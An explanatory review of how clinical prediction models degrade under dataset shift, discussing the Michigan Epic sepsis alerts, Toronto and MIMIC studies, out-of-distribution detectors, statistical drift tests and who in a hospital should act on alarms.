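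Hospitals can check a model by comparing its predictions with outcomes, but outcomes arrive late. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, so staff can't fully check a prediction made on 1 March until 15 March. Collecting enough outcomes to detect a change in risk takes longer still. Suppose an ICU discharges 100 patients a month, and a model gives them an average risk of death or readmission of 5% when the true risk has risen to 8%. After two months, the hospital would expect 10 of these events and see about 16. The standard deviation is about 3, so chance becomes an unlikely explanation only at that point.

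Treatment can also change the outcome that staff would use to check a model. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reported in July 2026 on a score that alerts emergency teams at 11 New Jersey hospitals when a patient reaches the highest risk level. After the score was introduced, the share of high-risk stays with an emergency team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. But suppose the alerts caused the drop. A model that correctly predicted 231 deaths per 1,000 patients without alerts would then appear to overestimate the risk, because only 186 would die with them.

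False alarms are harder to notice than missed cases. If a data fault makes a model flag many patients who are in no danger, few of them will die, and staff may credit their own quick response. The hospital can't tell false alarms from prevented deaths by looking only at the outcomes of flagged patients. It would need a comparison group, such as similar patients whose scores the staff never saw.

A model can fail in one group while its overall results look acceptable. Suppose it gives every patient a 10% risk of death. If mortality falls to 5% among surgical patients and rises to 15% in an equally large group of medical patients, the overall rate still matches the prediction.

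Subasri and colleagues found large differences between groups in the records of 143,049 patients from general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, testing for brain natriuretic peptide (BNP), a sign of heart strain, and for D-dimer, a sign of blood clots, fell at different times. After BNP testing fell, the AUROC dropped by 0.26 among patients with nervous system diseases. After D-dimer testing fell, it dropped by 0.16 among patients with digestive diseases and 0.11 among those with tumours.

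Performance also fell across the whole population on at least one measure, but an overall figure would not have shown which patients were worst affected. The sizes of the drops are uncertain. The researchers estimated margins of error by training the model five times, which does not account for how few deaths some groups may contain.

### Detectable shifts and harmful shifts

An OOD detector can show that patients' records differ from the training data, but not whether the model predicts worse for those patients. The 2020 study by Ulmer and colleagues lets readers compare the two, because its appendix reports how well the models predicted death in most of the groups used to test the detectors. The table shows mortality AUROCs for models trained without each group. It leaves out Bayes by Backprop, which predicted death poorly everywhere.

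| | Prediction held up | Prediction got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Some detectors separated the group | Patients from the other database: 0.84–0.91 | Newborns: 0.34–0.47 |
| Detectors failed to separate the group | Black patients in MIMIC-III: 0.83–0.85 | Emergency or urgent admissions in MIMIC-III: 0.71–0.75 |

For comparison, the same models reached between 0.82 and 0.85 on held-out patients from their own database.

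The claim that MIMIC-III and eICU are almost completely separate comes from a two-dimensional plot that places similar 588-column rows close together. Such plots can exaggerate gaps. Stronger evidence comes from a later benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, in which several detectors separated newer versions of the two databases well.

Most of the neural networks predicted death with an AUROC of 0.87 in the other database, slightly better than in their own. The study does not explain the improvement. The predicted risks could still be too high. If a network trained on MIMIC-III gave every eICU patient twice the correct risk, its AUROC would stay the same, but a hospital that sends alerts above a fixed risk would send far too many.

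Newborns are the clearest example of why a detector is useful. The models tended to predict a lower risk for newborns who died than for those who survived. This may be partly because a fast heart rate and low blood pressure are normal in newborns but can be signs of shock in adults.

The result for emergency admissions needs more careful interpretation because withholding emergency and urgent admissions, which make up 86.6% of MIMIC-III, left only about 2,000 elective stays for training, probably with few deaths. Ulmer and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 in their text and use it to warn that a model could confidently make poor predictions for patients whom no detector flags. They compare it with an AUROC of about 0.88 for elective patients, but that figure comes from different models trained on several times as much data.

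The low figure could therefore reflect a small training set as well as an unfamiliar group. Withholding White patients removed 71.2% of the training data, yet the AUROC for them was still 0.80 to 0.83. This suggests that the amount of data does not explain the whole drop, although about 4,300 stays remained. In eICU, where emergency admissions were only 2.8% of the data, their AUROC was about 0.82. Training a model on 2,000 randomly chosen stays and testing it on emergency patients would show how much the size of the training set matters.

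Even with this uncertainty, the four cases show that a detector's result is not enough to decide whether to use a model's score. The model still ranked patients from the other database well, so a hospital that withheld all their scores would have lost useful information. If a hospital had instead trusted every unflagged score, it would have relied on a weaker model for its emergency patients.

### The same inputs with a different outcome

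Some harmful shifts leave no trace in the inputs at all. Suppose that a model uses only one input, whether a patient's lactate is high, and that a new treatment then saves many of the patients with high lactate. Each period has 1,000 patients:

| | Died before | Survived before | Died after | Survived after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 80 | 120 | 20 | 180 |
| Normal lactate | 40 | 760 | 40 | 760 |

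The model, trained on the earlier patients, predicts a 40% risk of death for patients with high lactate and 5% for those with normal lactate. After the new treatment is introduced, the true risks are 10% and 5%. The model still predicts 120 deaths, but only 60 patients die. Its AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.57 because most of the remaining deaths occur among patients with normal lactate.

In this example, p(y | x), the chance of death given the inputs, has changed between the two periods. Researchers often call this concept drift. No detector that uses only the inputs can detect it. Both periods have 200 patients with high lactate and 800 with normal lactate, so the input distribution p(x) is identical. Any novelty score f(x) therefore has the same distribution in both periods, and its AUROC for telling later patients from earlier ones is exactly 0.5. Adding more patients or testing for differences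 between the two populations' inputs would not help.

Finlayson and colleagues cite a less extreme case from practice, a study of a model for heart disease in England whose predicted risks became less accurate over time. The study's researchers attributed most of the change to the spread of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol.

Real treatments often leave some trace, such as a drug order or a faster fall in lactate. A detector could pick this up if its table included the right column, but the hospital would have to know which column to add. Even if the detector flagged every patient who received the drug, the hospital would still need patient outcomes to tell whether the predicted risks were now too high or too low.

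### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital used the model to alert staff but switched the alerts off in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19.

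The model had performed poorly even before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843, about 12%, involved sepsis.

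Epic had reported much better results, and part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined it by billing codes alone, which the hospital's researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A model that looks accurate under one definition of its outcome can therefore fail under another.

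In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the spurious alerts of April 2020 to changes in the patient population during the pandemic. They argue that these changes fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many patients had a fever because of a virus, so fever became weaker evidence of a bacterial infection.

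Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the weeks three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

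Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which removed many low-risk patients. If the only change had been that 3,525 people without alerts stayed at home, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase, to 21%, must have come from more patients having high scores.

The researchers did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave needed intensive care or died, so the alerts may often have identified people who were seriously ill, though not with bacterial sepsis. Even correct alerts can disrupt a ward that has too few staff to respond. The count of alerts therefore confirms the extra burden on nurses, but not Finlayson and colleagues' explanation for it.

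Nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI stopped the alerts three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission. This failure wasn't silent, because false alarms interrupt people at work. If the pandemic had lowered the scores instead, the model would have missed more cases without producing extra alerts for staff to report. The 1,709 stays with missed sepsis in 2018 and 2019 are closer to a silent failure, and counting them required a retrospective study.

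An OOD detector might have flagged some COVID-19 patients, as the flow model did in Amsterdam, though the Amsterdam patients differed from the comparison group in more than their disease. On an ordinary ward, a detector trained on patients from before 2020 might not have flagged a feverish patient with low oxygen, because influenza and other kinds of pneumonia look similar.

The hospital would also have had to decide what to do with each flag. Showing a warning next to every doubtful alert would have given busy nurses more to read. Suppressing sepsis alerts for flagged patients would have reduced the burden, but some of those patients would also have had bacterial sepsis. Even without a detector, a daily count of alerts would have shown that something had changed.

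A detector would have helped little with the earlier failure. The patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* were the hospital's ordinary patients, so a detector trained on the hospital's own records would have classified most of them as in-distribution, even though the model predicted their sepsis badly.

Michigan later resumed the alerts. In 2022, Epic released a revised model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The revised model's AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan and up to 0.92 elsewhere, and it performed better than the original at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

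The revised model's results still depend on how and where researchers measure them. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.82 when researchers counted each visit once, but 0.72 when they counted every score and checked whether sepsis followed during the stay. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases, even with no change in its patients.

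### After a change of code, assay or record system

The causes of the Michigan failure were unusually visible. A change in how a hospital codes diagnoses or measures blood values is much less noticeable, although it can alter a model's inputs overnight. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of insurance claims which found that when the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of its diagnosis codes, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20%. They also report that after a change in codes and payment rules, diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, while reported mortality among patients with sepsis fell.

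These examples all predate 2025 and document changes in data, not the failure of a model in use. There seem to be very few detailed public accounts from 2025 and 2026 of a deployed model that got worse after such a change. The Toronto study, published in 2025, comes closest, but it simulated deployment on records that end in August 2020.

In February 2015, two of the hospitals introduced a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. The older test was rarely positive except after a heart attack, whereas newer ones can be positive for many other reasons. Subasri and colleagues compared a mortality model's predictions before and after the change and detected no shift, although the new test could have disturbed the model. Their method could miss a change in what troponin results mean if the overall pattern of predictions stayed the same.

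Accuracy for some patient groups dropped instead when the hospital ran fewer BNP and D-dimer tests. The hospital's habits had changed, but the tests may still have measured the same thing. The shifts occurred in 2015 and 2018, although the paper is inconsistent about which test changed first.

The shortage of published cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured programme for maintaining models at the institutions their experts described. They also argue that hospitals have a reason not to look for failures, since they are not always legally liable for harm they claim not to have known about.

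In August 2026, the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its error-reporting network to problems with AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). This may lead to better records, but somebody has to notice an error before they can report it, so silent failures will probably remain under-represented.

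## Detecting a change in the patient population and acting on it

A hospital can check for a change in its patients without waiting for staff to report errors, by comparing a group of recent patients with a group of earlier ones. This can reveal a change too small to show in any single record. Someone must then decide how to respond.

### Why a group reveals more than one patient

Suppose a detector's novelty scores have a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary patients, and a change in referrals raises the average by 0.2. A random new patient then scores higher than a random old one with probability Φ(0.2 / √2) ≈ 0.56. This probability is the detector's AUROC, and it is so close to the 0.5 expected from guessing that no threshold for single patients can work well.

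Averaging cancels most of the variation between patients. The mean of n independent scores has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.05 for 400 patients. A shift of 0.2 is then 4 standard errors, which would happen by chance in about one in 30,000 comparisons.

The price is delay. For a 90% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.2)² ≈ 214 patients.

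An ICU with 100 discharges a month would wait about two months, and one with 20 a month would wait nearly eleven. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many patients.

Checks on groups can't replace checks on individuals, because a group's average score changes little when only a few patients are different. Suppose 2% of patients have a new disease that raises their scores by 1.9 standard deviations. A detector would separate them from the others with an AUROC of 0.91, but the overall average would rise by only 0.038 standard deviations, and the hospital would need about 5,900 patients to detect the change.

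### Two-sample tests step by step

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests with known error rates. When looking for a change in the inputs, the null hypothesis is that old and new patients come from the same distribution, p_old(x) = p_new(x). A permutation test is one way to check it:

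1. Choose a reference group of earlier patients and a group of recent ones.
2. Compute a number that measures how much the groups differ, such as the difference between their average novelty scores.
3. Pool all the patients, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the number again. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the share of random divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value, and the hospital raises an alarm if it falls below a level chosen in advance, such as 0.05.

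Suppose four old patients score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four new ones score 4, 6, 7 and 8. The new patients' average is 3.5 higher. There are 70 ways to divide these eight patients into a first and second group of four, and the second group's average exceeds the first's by 3.5 or more in only 2 of them. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029.

A comparison of averages misses changes in spread or in the relations between columns. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect these too. It uses a function k that gives two records a similarity between 0 and 1:

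MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If the two groups come from the same population, earlier patients resemble new patients about as much as they resemble each other, and the test result is near zero. Dolin and colleagues warn that such tests need more patients as the number of columns grows, so researchers usually reduce the records to fewer columns first.

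The tests also assume that patients within each period are independent. Suppose a hospital enters 400 daily rows from 100 patients whose condition barely changes from day to day. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the true standard error of the average is close to 0.1, but the test assumes 0.05. A one-sided test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would then have a rate of about 20%.

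Repeated testing creates more false alarms. A hospital that tests daily at the 5% level should expect about 18 a year even if nothing changes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids separate tests by adding up evidence across patients. Suppose a model normally flags 20% of patients as high risk, and the hospital wants to detect a doubling in the odds of a flag, which would raise the share to 33%. Each flagged patient adds ln(0.333 / 0.2) = 0.51 to the total, and each unflagged patient subtracts 0.18. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and the chart signals an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

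Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used charts of this kind, adjusted for age and sex, to monitor chest X-ray software with data from two NHS trusts. For each finding, they simulated 5,000 runs of a stable model and set the limit so that about 5% of the runs would cause a false alarm. The charts showed few changes. The study supports their claim that such monitoring is feasible, but does not establish how reliably it would catch a real failure. The team included staff from the company that makes the monitoring platform.

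### Shifts in seven Toronto hospitals

In the Toronto study, Subasri and colleagues looked for a shift in their mortality model's outputs instead of its inputs. They ran the 91-variable model on a reference group and a comparison group, then used MMD to compare the two sets of predictions. This test doesn't require outcomes from the new patients. They chose it over several alternatives because it did best on artificial shifts, which they made by adding noise or swapping variables.

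| Change | Detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly in younger groups |
| Men compared with women | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| Academic and community hospitals | Only for models moved from community to academic hospitals |
| More sensitive troponin test | No |
| Fewer BNP or D-dimer tests | Yes |
| COVID-19, whole period together | No |
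| COVID-19, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The two COVID-19 results are compatible, because pooling data over a long period can hide a short change. Suppose an ICU admits 400 patients a month and scores rise by 0.2 standard deviations for only one month. That month's average is 4 standard errors above the reference. The six-month average rises by 0.033 standard deviations, which is only 1.6 standard errors despite the larger sample.

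The test detects a change in predicted risks, even when the predictions are accurate. For example, it will trigger if a hospital admits more young patients, because their predicted risks are lower. The method was originally designed to detect a change in how common an outcome is, assuming that patients with a given outcome have the same mix of characteristics as before. Like a detector that uses only the inputs, it can miss concept drift.

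Subasri and colleagues therefore judged harm separately, using known outcomes. They measured the change in AUROC and in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when more of the patients a model ranks as high risk die. When a model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC for patients under 65 rose by 0.07, but its AUPRC fell by 0.26. AUPRC depends on how common deaths are, so part of that fall may reflect lower mortality. For patients aged 65 or over, AUROC fell by 0.05 and AUPRC by 0.02.

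The researchers also simulated 18 months of use, from March 2019 to August 2020, and retrained the model whenever the test detected a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings used 1,000 hospital stays for each test, a p-value threshold of 0.01 and the previous 60 days of data for retraining. Longer training made the model overfit the recent patients and lose what it had learned from earlier ones.

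The paper reports that, during the pandemic, retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged (standard deviation 0.02, p = 0.007). An increase that large is hard to believe. If the retrained model had an AUROC of 0.87, about the highest reported for any diagnostic group, the unchanged model would have had 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Elsewhere in the paper, training on data from all seven hospitals improved AUROC by only 0.04. The 0.44 figure could be a misprint, so the result is better evidence that retraining helped than that it helped by this much.

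The settings would also be hard to copy at a single hospital. If the patients were spread evenly, each hospital would have seen about 160 new patients a month, so collecting 1,000 stays would take months even with readmissions. Retraining also requires outcomes, which the test that triggers it does not need.

### Yearly changes in MIMIC-IV

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) asked in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* whether changes in the data alone could warn of changes in performance. They divided 239,246 MIMIC-IV admissions into 12 yearly groups from 2008 to 2019. The records contained age, sex, ethnicity, and broad categories of diagnosis and procedure codes. The researchers reduced each record to three numbers, estimated the distribution of those numbers for each year, and drew a map on which years with similar distributions lie close together.

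They then trained models on each year to predict death in hospital and tested them on every year. A second map placed years close together if the models performed similarly on them. A clustering method divided each map into two groups:

| Map | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | 2008–2014 | 2015–2019 |
| Share of deaths that random forests detected | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |

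Models performed best when the training and test years were on the same side of the divide. Fernández-Narro and colleagues tested whether the two groupings matched more closely than expected by chance, and nearly all the p-values were 0.02 or 0.03.

These p-values probably overstate the evidence. The test treats the 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other, so each map in effect splits the timeline in two at one of 11 places. Two splits chosen at random would fall in the same place or one year apart in 31 of 121 cases, or 26%.

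Coincidence is less likely because the US changed its diagnosis codes in 2015. The divide remained even after the researchers grouped the old and new codes into common categories. The study is therefore good evidence that one large coding change affected both the data and the models, but weaker evidence that smaller changes on such a map would predict a loss of accuracy.

The dates are also uncertain, because MIMIC-IV hides exact admission dates and the assigned years can be off by one. The main conclusions held when the analysis used the original three-year groups instead. In a hospital, the codes would come too late for a model that runs during the stay, and a yearly map would show a change only slowly. The part of the method that looks for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes also needs outcome data.

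### Disagreement as a sign of deterioration

The third approach tries to ignore harmless shifts. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, which looks for disagreement between several plausible versions of a model, as an ensemble does, but in groups of new patients instead of single ones. It has three stages:

1. Researchers train a network whose last layer gives a range of possible outputs for each patient. The average output is the prediction doctors see.
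2. They take a batch of held-out ordinary patients and draw many alternative sets of predictions. For each set, they count how often the predicted class, death or survival, differs from the main prediction, and they keep the highest rate. Repeating this for many batches shows which rates are normal.
3. In the hospital, the software computes the same highest rate for each new batch. It raises an alarm if the rate exceeds, say, 95% of the normal ones.

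If the highest rate is usually 6% to 9% and a new batch reaches 14%, the alarm sounds. The hospital can run this check without outcomes or the original training data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days on general medicine wards. They trained the model on patients from before 2018, and its accuracy barely changed in later half-years. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the other methods raised alarms more often. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell and all the methods detected the change. D3M's advantage on the hospital data was therefore that it raised fewer unnecessary alarms.

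It is unreliable with small batches. On a public heart disease dataset, where moving between hospitals is known to lower accuracy, the methods detected the following share of deteriorations:

| Method | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the model's outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| Classifier that separates old from new patients | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Detectron, an older disagreement method | 24% | 57% | 82% |
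| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |

With 50 patients, the D3M result had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs. Detectron did better with 20 or 50 patients, but it needs the training data and has to train more networks while the model is in use.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so it does not cover a new treatment that changes survival. It also assumes that the proportion of patients in any given set differs by at most κ between the two populations. The proof that disagreement implies deterioration requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error rate on ordinary patients.

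That condition can't be met, because the patients on whom two models disagree are themselves a set of patients, so their share can rise by at most κ. The argument does show the reverse, that if the model gets worse, at least one plausible alternative will disagree with it more often than before. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of harm, and the support for D3M comes mainly from its experiments.

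Nguyen and colleagues also describe a case in which no number of patients is enough to detect a change. Suppose a model is so poorly trained that one alternative model disagrees with it on 20% of ordinary patients. If disagreement with another alternative rises from 5% to 15% among new patients, the highest disagreement rate across the alternatives stays at 20% or below, so the alarm does not go off. A more accurate model makes this less likely.

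### How many flags would be correct

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are OOD, and a detector is set to catch 95% of them, with a false-positive rate of 40%. It flags 19 OOD patients and 392 of the 980 in-distribution patients, so only 4.6% of its flags are correct.

If scores are normally distributed, this is the detector from the new-disease example, with an AUROC of 0.91. The table compares it with one whose scores differ by only 0.2 standard deviations:

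| Detector and setting | Correct flags | Missed patients | False flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.91, catches 95% of OOD patients | 19 | 1 | 392 | 4.6% |
| AUROC 0.91, flags 5% of ID patients | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| AUROC 0.56, catches 95% of OOD patients | 19 | 1 | 907 | 2.1% |

The weaker detector has an FPR@95 of about 93%, so its flags are hardly more informative than choosing patients at random, which would be correct 2% of the time. Many of the near-OOD tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, such as the age splits, had AUROCs in this range or lower, so a hospital can expect similar numbers of false flags for such groups.

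Raising the better detector's threshold makes it more practical, but it then misses 8 of the 20 patients. If a review takes five minutes, staff would spend 34 hours per 1,000 patients at the lower threshold and about five hours at the higher one.

### What to do after a flag

Withholding the score protects the 19 OOD patients from a possibly misleading prediction, but it also denies a score to 392 patients the model was built for. It therefore reduces total harm only if a misleading score is more than about 21 times (392/19) as harmful as a missing one. That may be true if doctors would send a patient home because of the score, but it is unlikely if the score is only one of many things they consider.

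The patients whose scores are withheld may also be among the sickest, as were those flagged by Burkhart and colleagues' isolation forest. A hospital should count how often the detector flags patients in each age group, ethnic group and level of illness severity before it withholds any scores.

Showing the score with a warning keeps it available to everyone, but staff may learn to ignore a warning that is right one time in twenty. They may also come to trust the model too much. In Luis and colleagues' study, readers at one of the two sites accepted the X-ray software's findings more often over successive sessions. The researchers suggest this was growing automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer without enough scrutiny. The evidence is weak because each site had only four readers, and the study tested software for reading images rather than risk scores.

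Having a clinician review a flag makes the most sense when the flag shows what triggered it. A nurse can correct a temperature of 375 in seconds, but a flag for an unusual combination of blood values may leave a doctor with nothing specific to check. Reviewers also need a rule for what to do next, such as ignoring the score when deciding whether to discharge a patient.

Recalibration is suited to a change in the patient population, not to a single patient. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for a large group of patients and 15% die. Adding 0.46 to every patient's log-odds raises the 10% predictions to 15%, and it also raises a prediction of 40% to 51%. Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so a model that no longer ranks them correctly needs to be retrained or replaced.

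Before changing the model, the hospital should check whether a software update or renamed laboratory test caused the alarm. Recalibrating to faulty data would leave the predictions wrong once somebody repaired the fault. If the data are sound, Dolin and colleagues recommend a second test, which asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ:

H₀: M_old − M_new ≤ τ

Here M is a measure of performance, such as the share of correct predictions. This test needs outcomes, often many of them. Suppose 90% of predictions used to be correct, the hospital tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points, and the true figure is now 85%. The hospital would need roughly 2,600 outcomes for a 90% chance of detecting that the drop exceeds its limit. With 100 outcomes, the chance would be about one in six, so a model may pass the test only because too few outcomes were available.

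Automatic retraining, as in the Toronto simulation, would act faster. Dolin and colleagues object that a constantly changing model is hard to audit and can follow random fluctuations, losing accuracy unnoticed. Subasri and colleagues acknowledge the risk of feedback loops, in which a model learns from outcomes that its own predictions have influenced. As a compromise, an alarm could start the retraining, but people would compare the old and new versions before doctors use the new one.

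### Who has to act

Different people carry out these responses. A doctor can decide what to do about one flagged patient, but only technical staff can repair a data feed, and neither would normally have the authority to switch a model off for the whole hospital. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that data stewards or a governance committee review the alarms. Michigan's committee for clinical AI had the authority to switch a model off in 2020, so the hospital could stop its sepsis alerts within weeks.

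Many hospitals have no such arrangement. Owens and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which several professions help introduce a model but nobody is clearly responsible for maintaining it. A senior informatics officer at a large academic centre told them that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had started with yearly checks. Another expert said predictions always drift, partly because work differs between Mondays and Fridays. Staff who compare a holiday week with an ordinary month would therefore get alarms with no medical cause.

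Small hospitals are at a disadvantage because they have fewer staff to monitor a model and need longer to collect enough patients for any test. One legal expert warned Owens and colleagues that developers watch their models at large academic centres but have no idea how well they work at small community ones. A developer could pool results from many small hospitals, but a fault at one of them might then not show up in the average.

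Monitoring systems also need maintenance. At one of the two NHS trusts, the researchers extracted their data after the platform's 30-day storage period had ended, so they could report input and output monitoring only for the other trust.

Official guidance is clearer about the need for monitoring than about how to do it. According to Dolin and colleagues, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on software as a medical device emphasises continued evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework also treats monitoring after deployment as essential. Yet a 2024 review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

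Subasri and colleagues add that in 2025 the rules did not clearly define which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorisation. In September 2026, Luis and colleagues wrote that standard frameworks and practical guidance were still lacking, including guidance on which measures to track, and that it was unclear who was responsible for what. A hospital that introduces a model must therefore decide in advance who receives each alarm, how soon they must respond and who may switch the model off.
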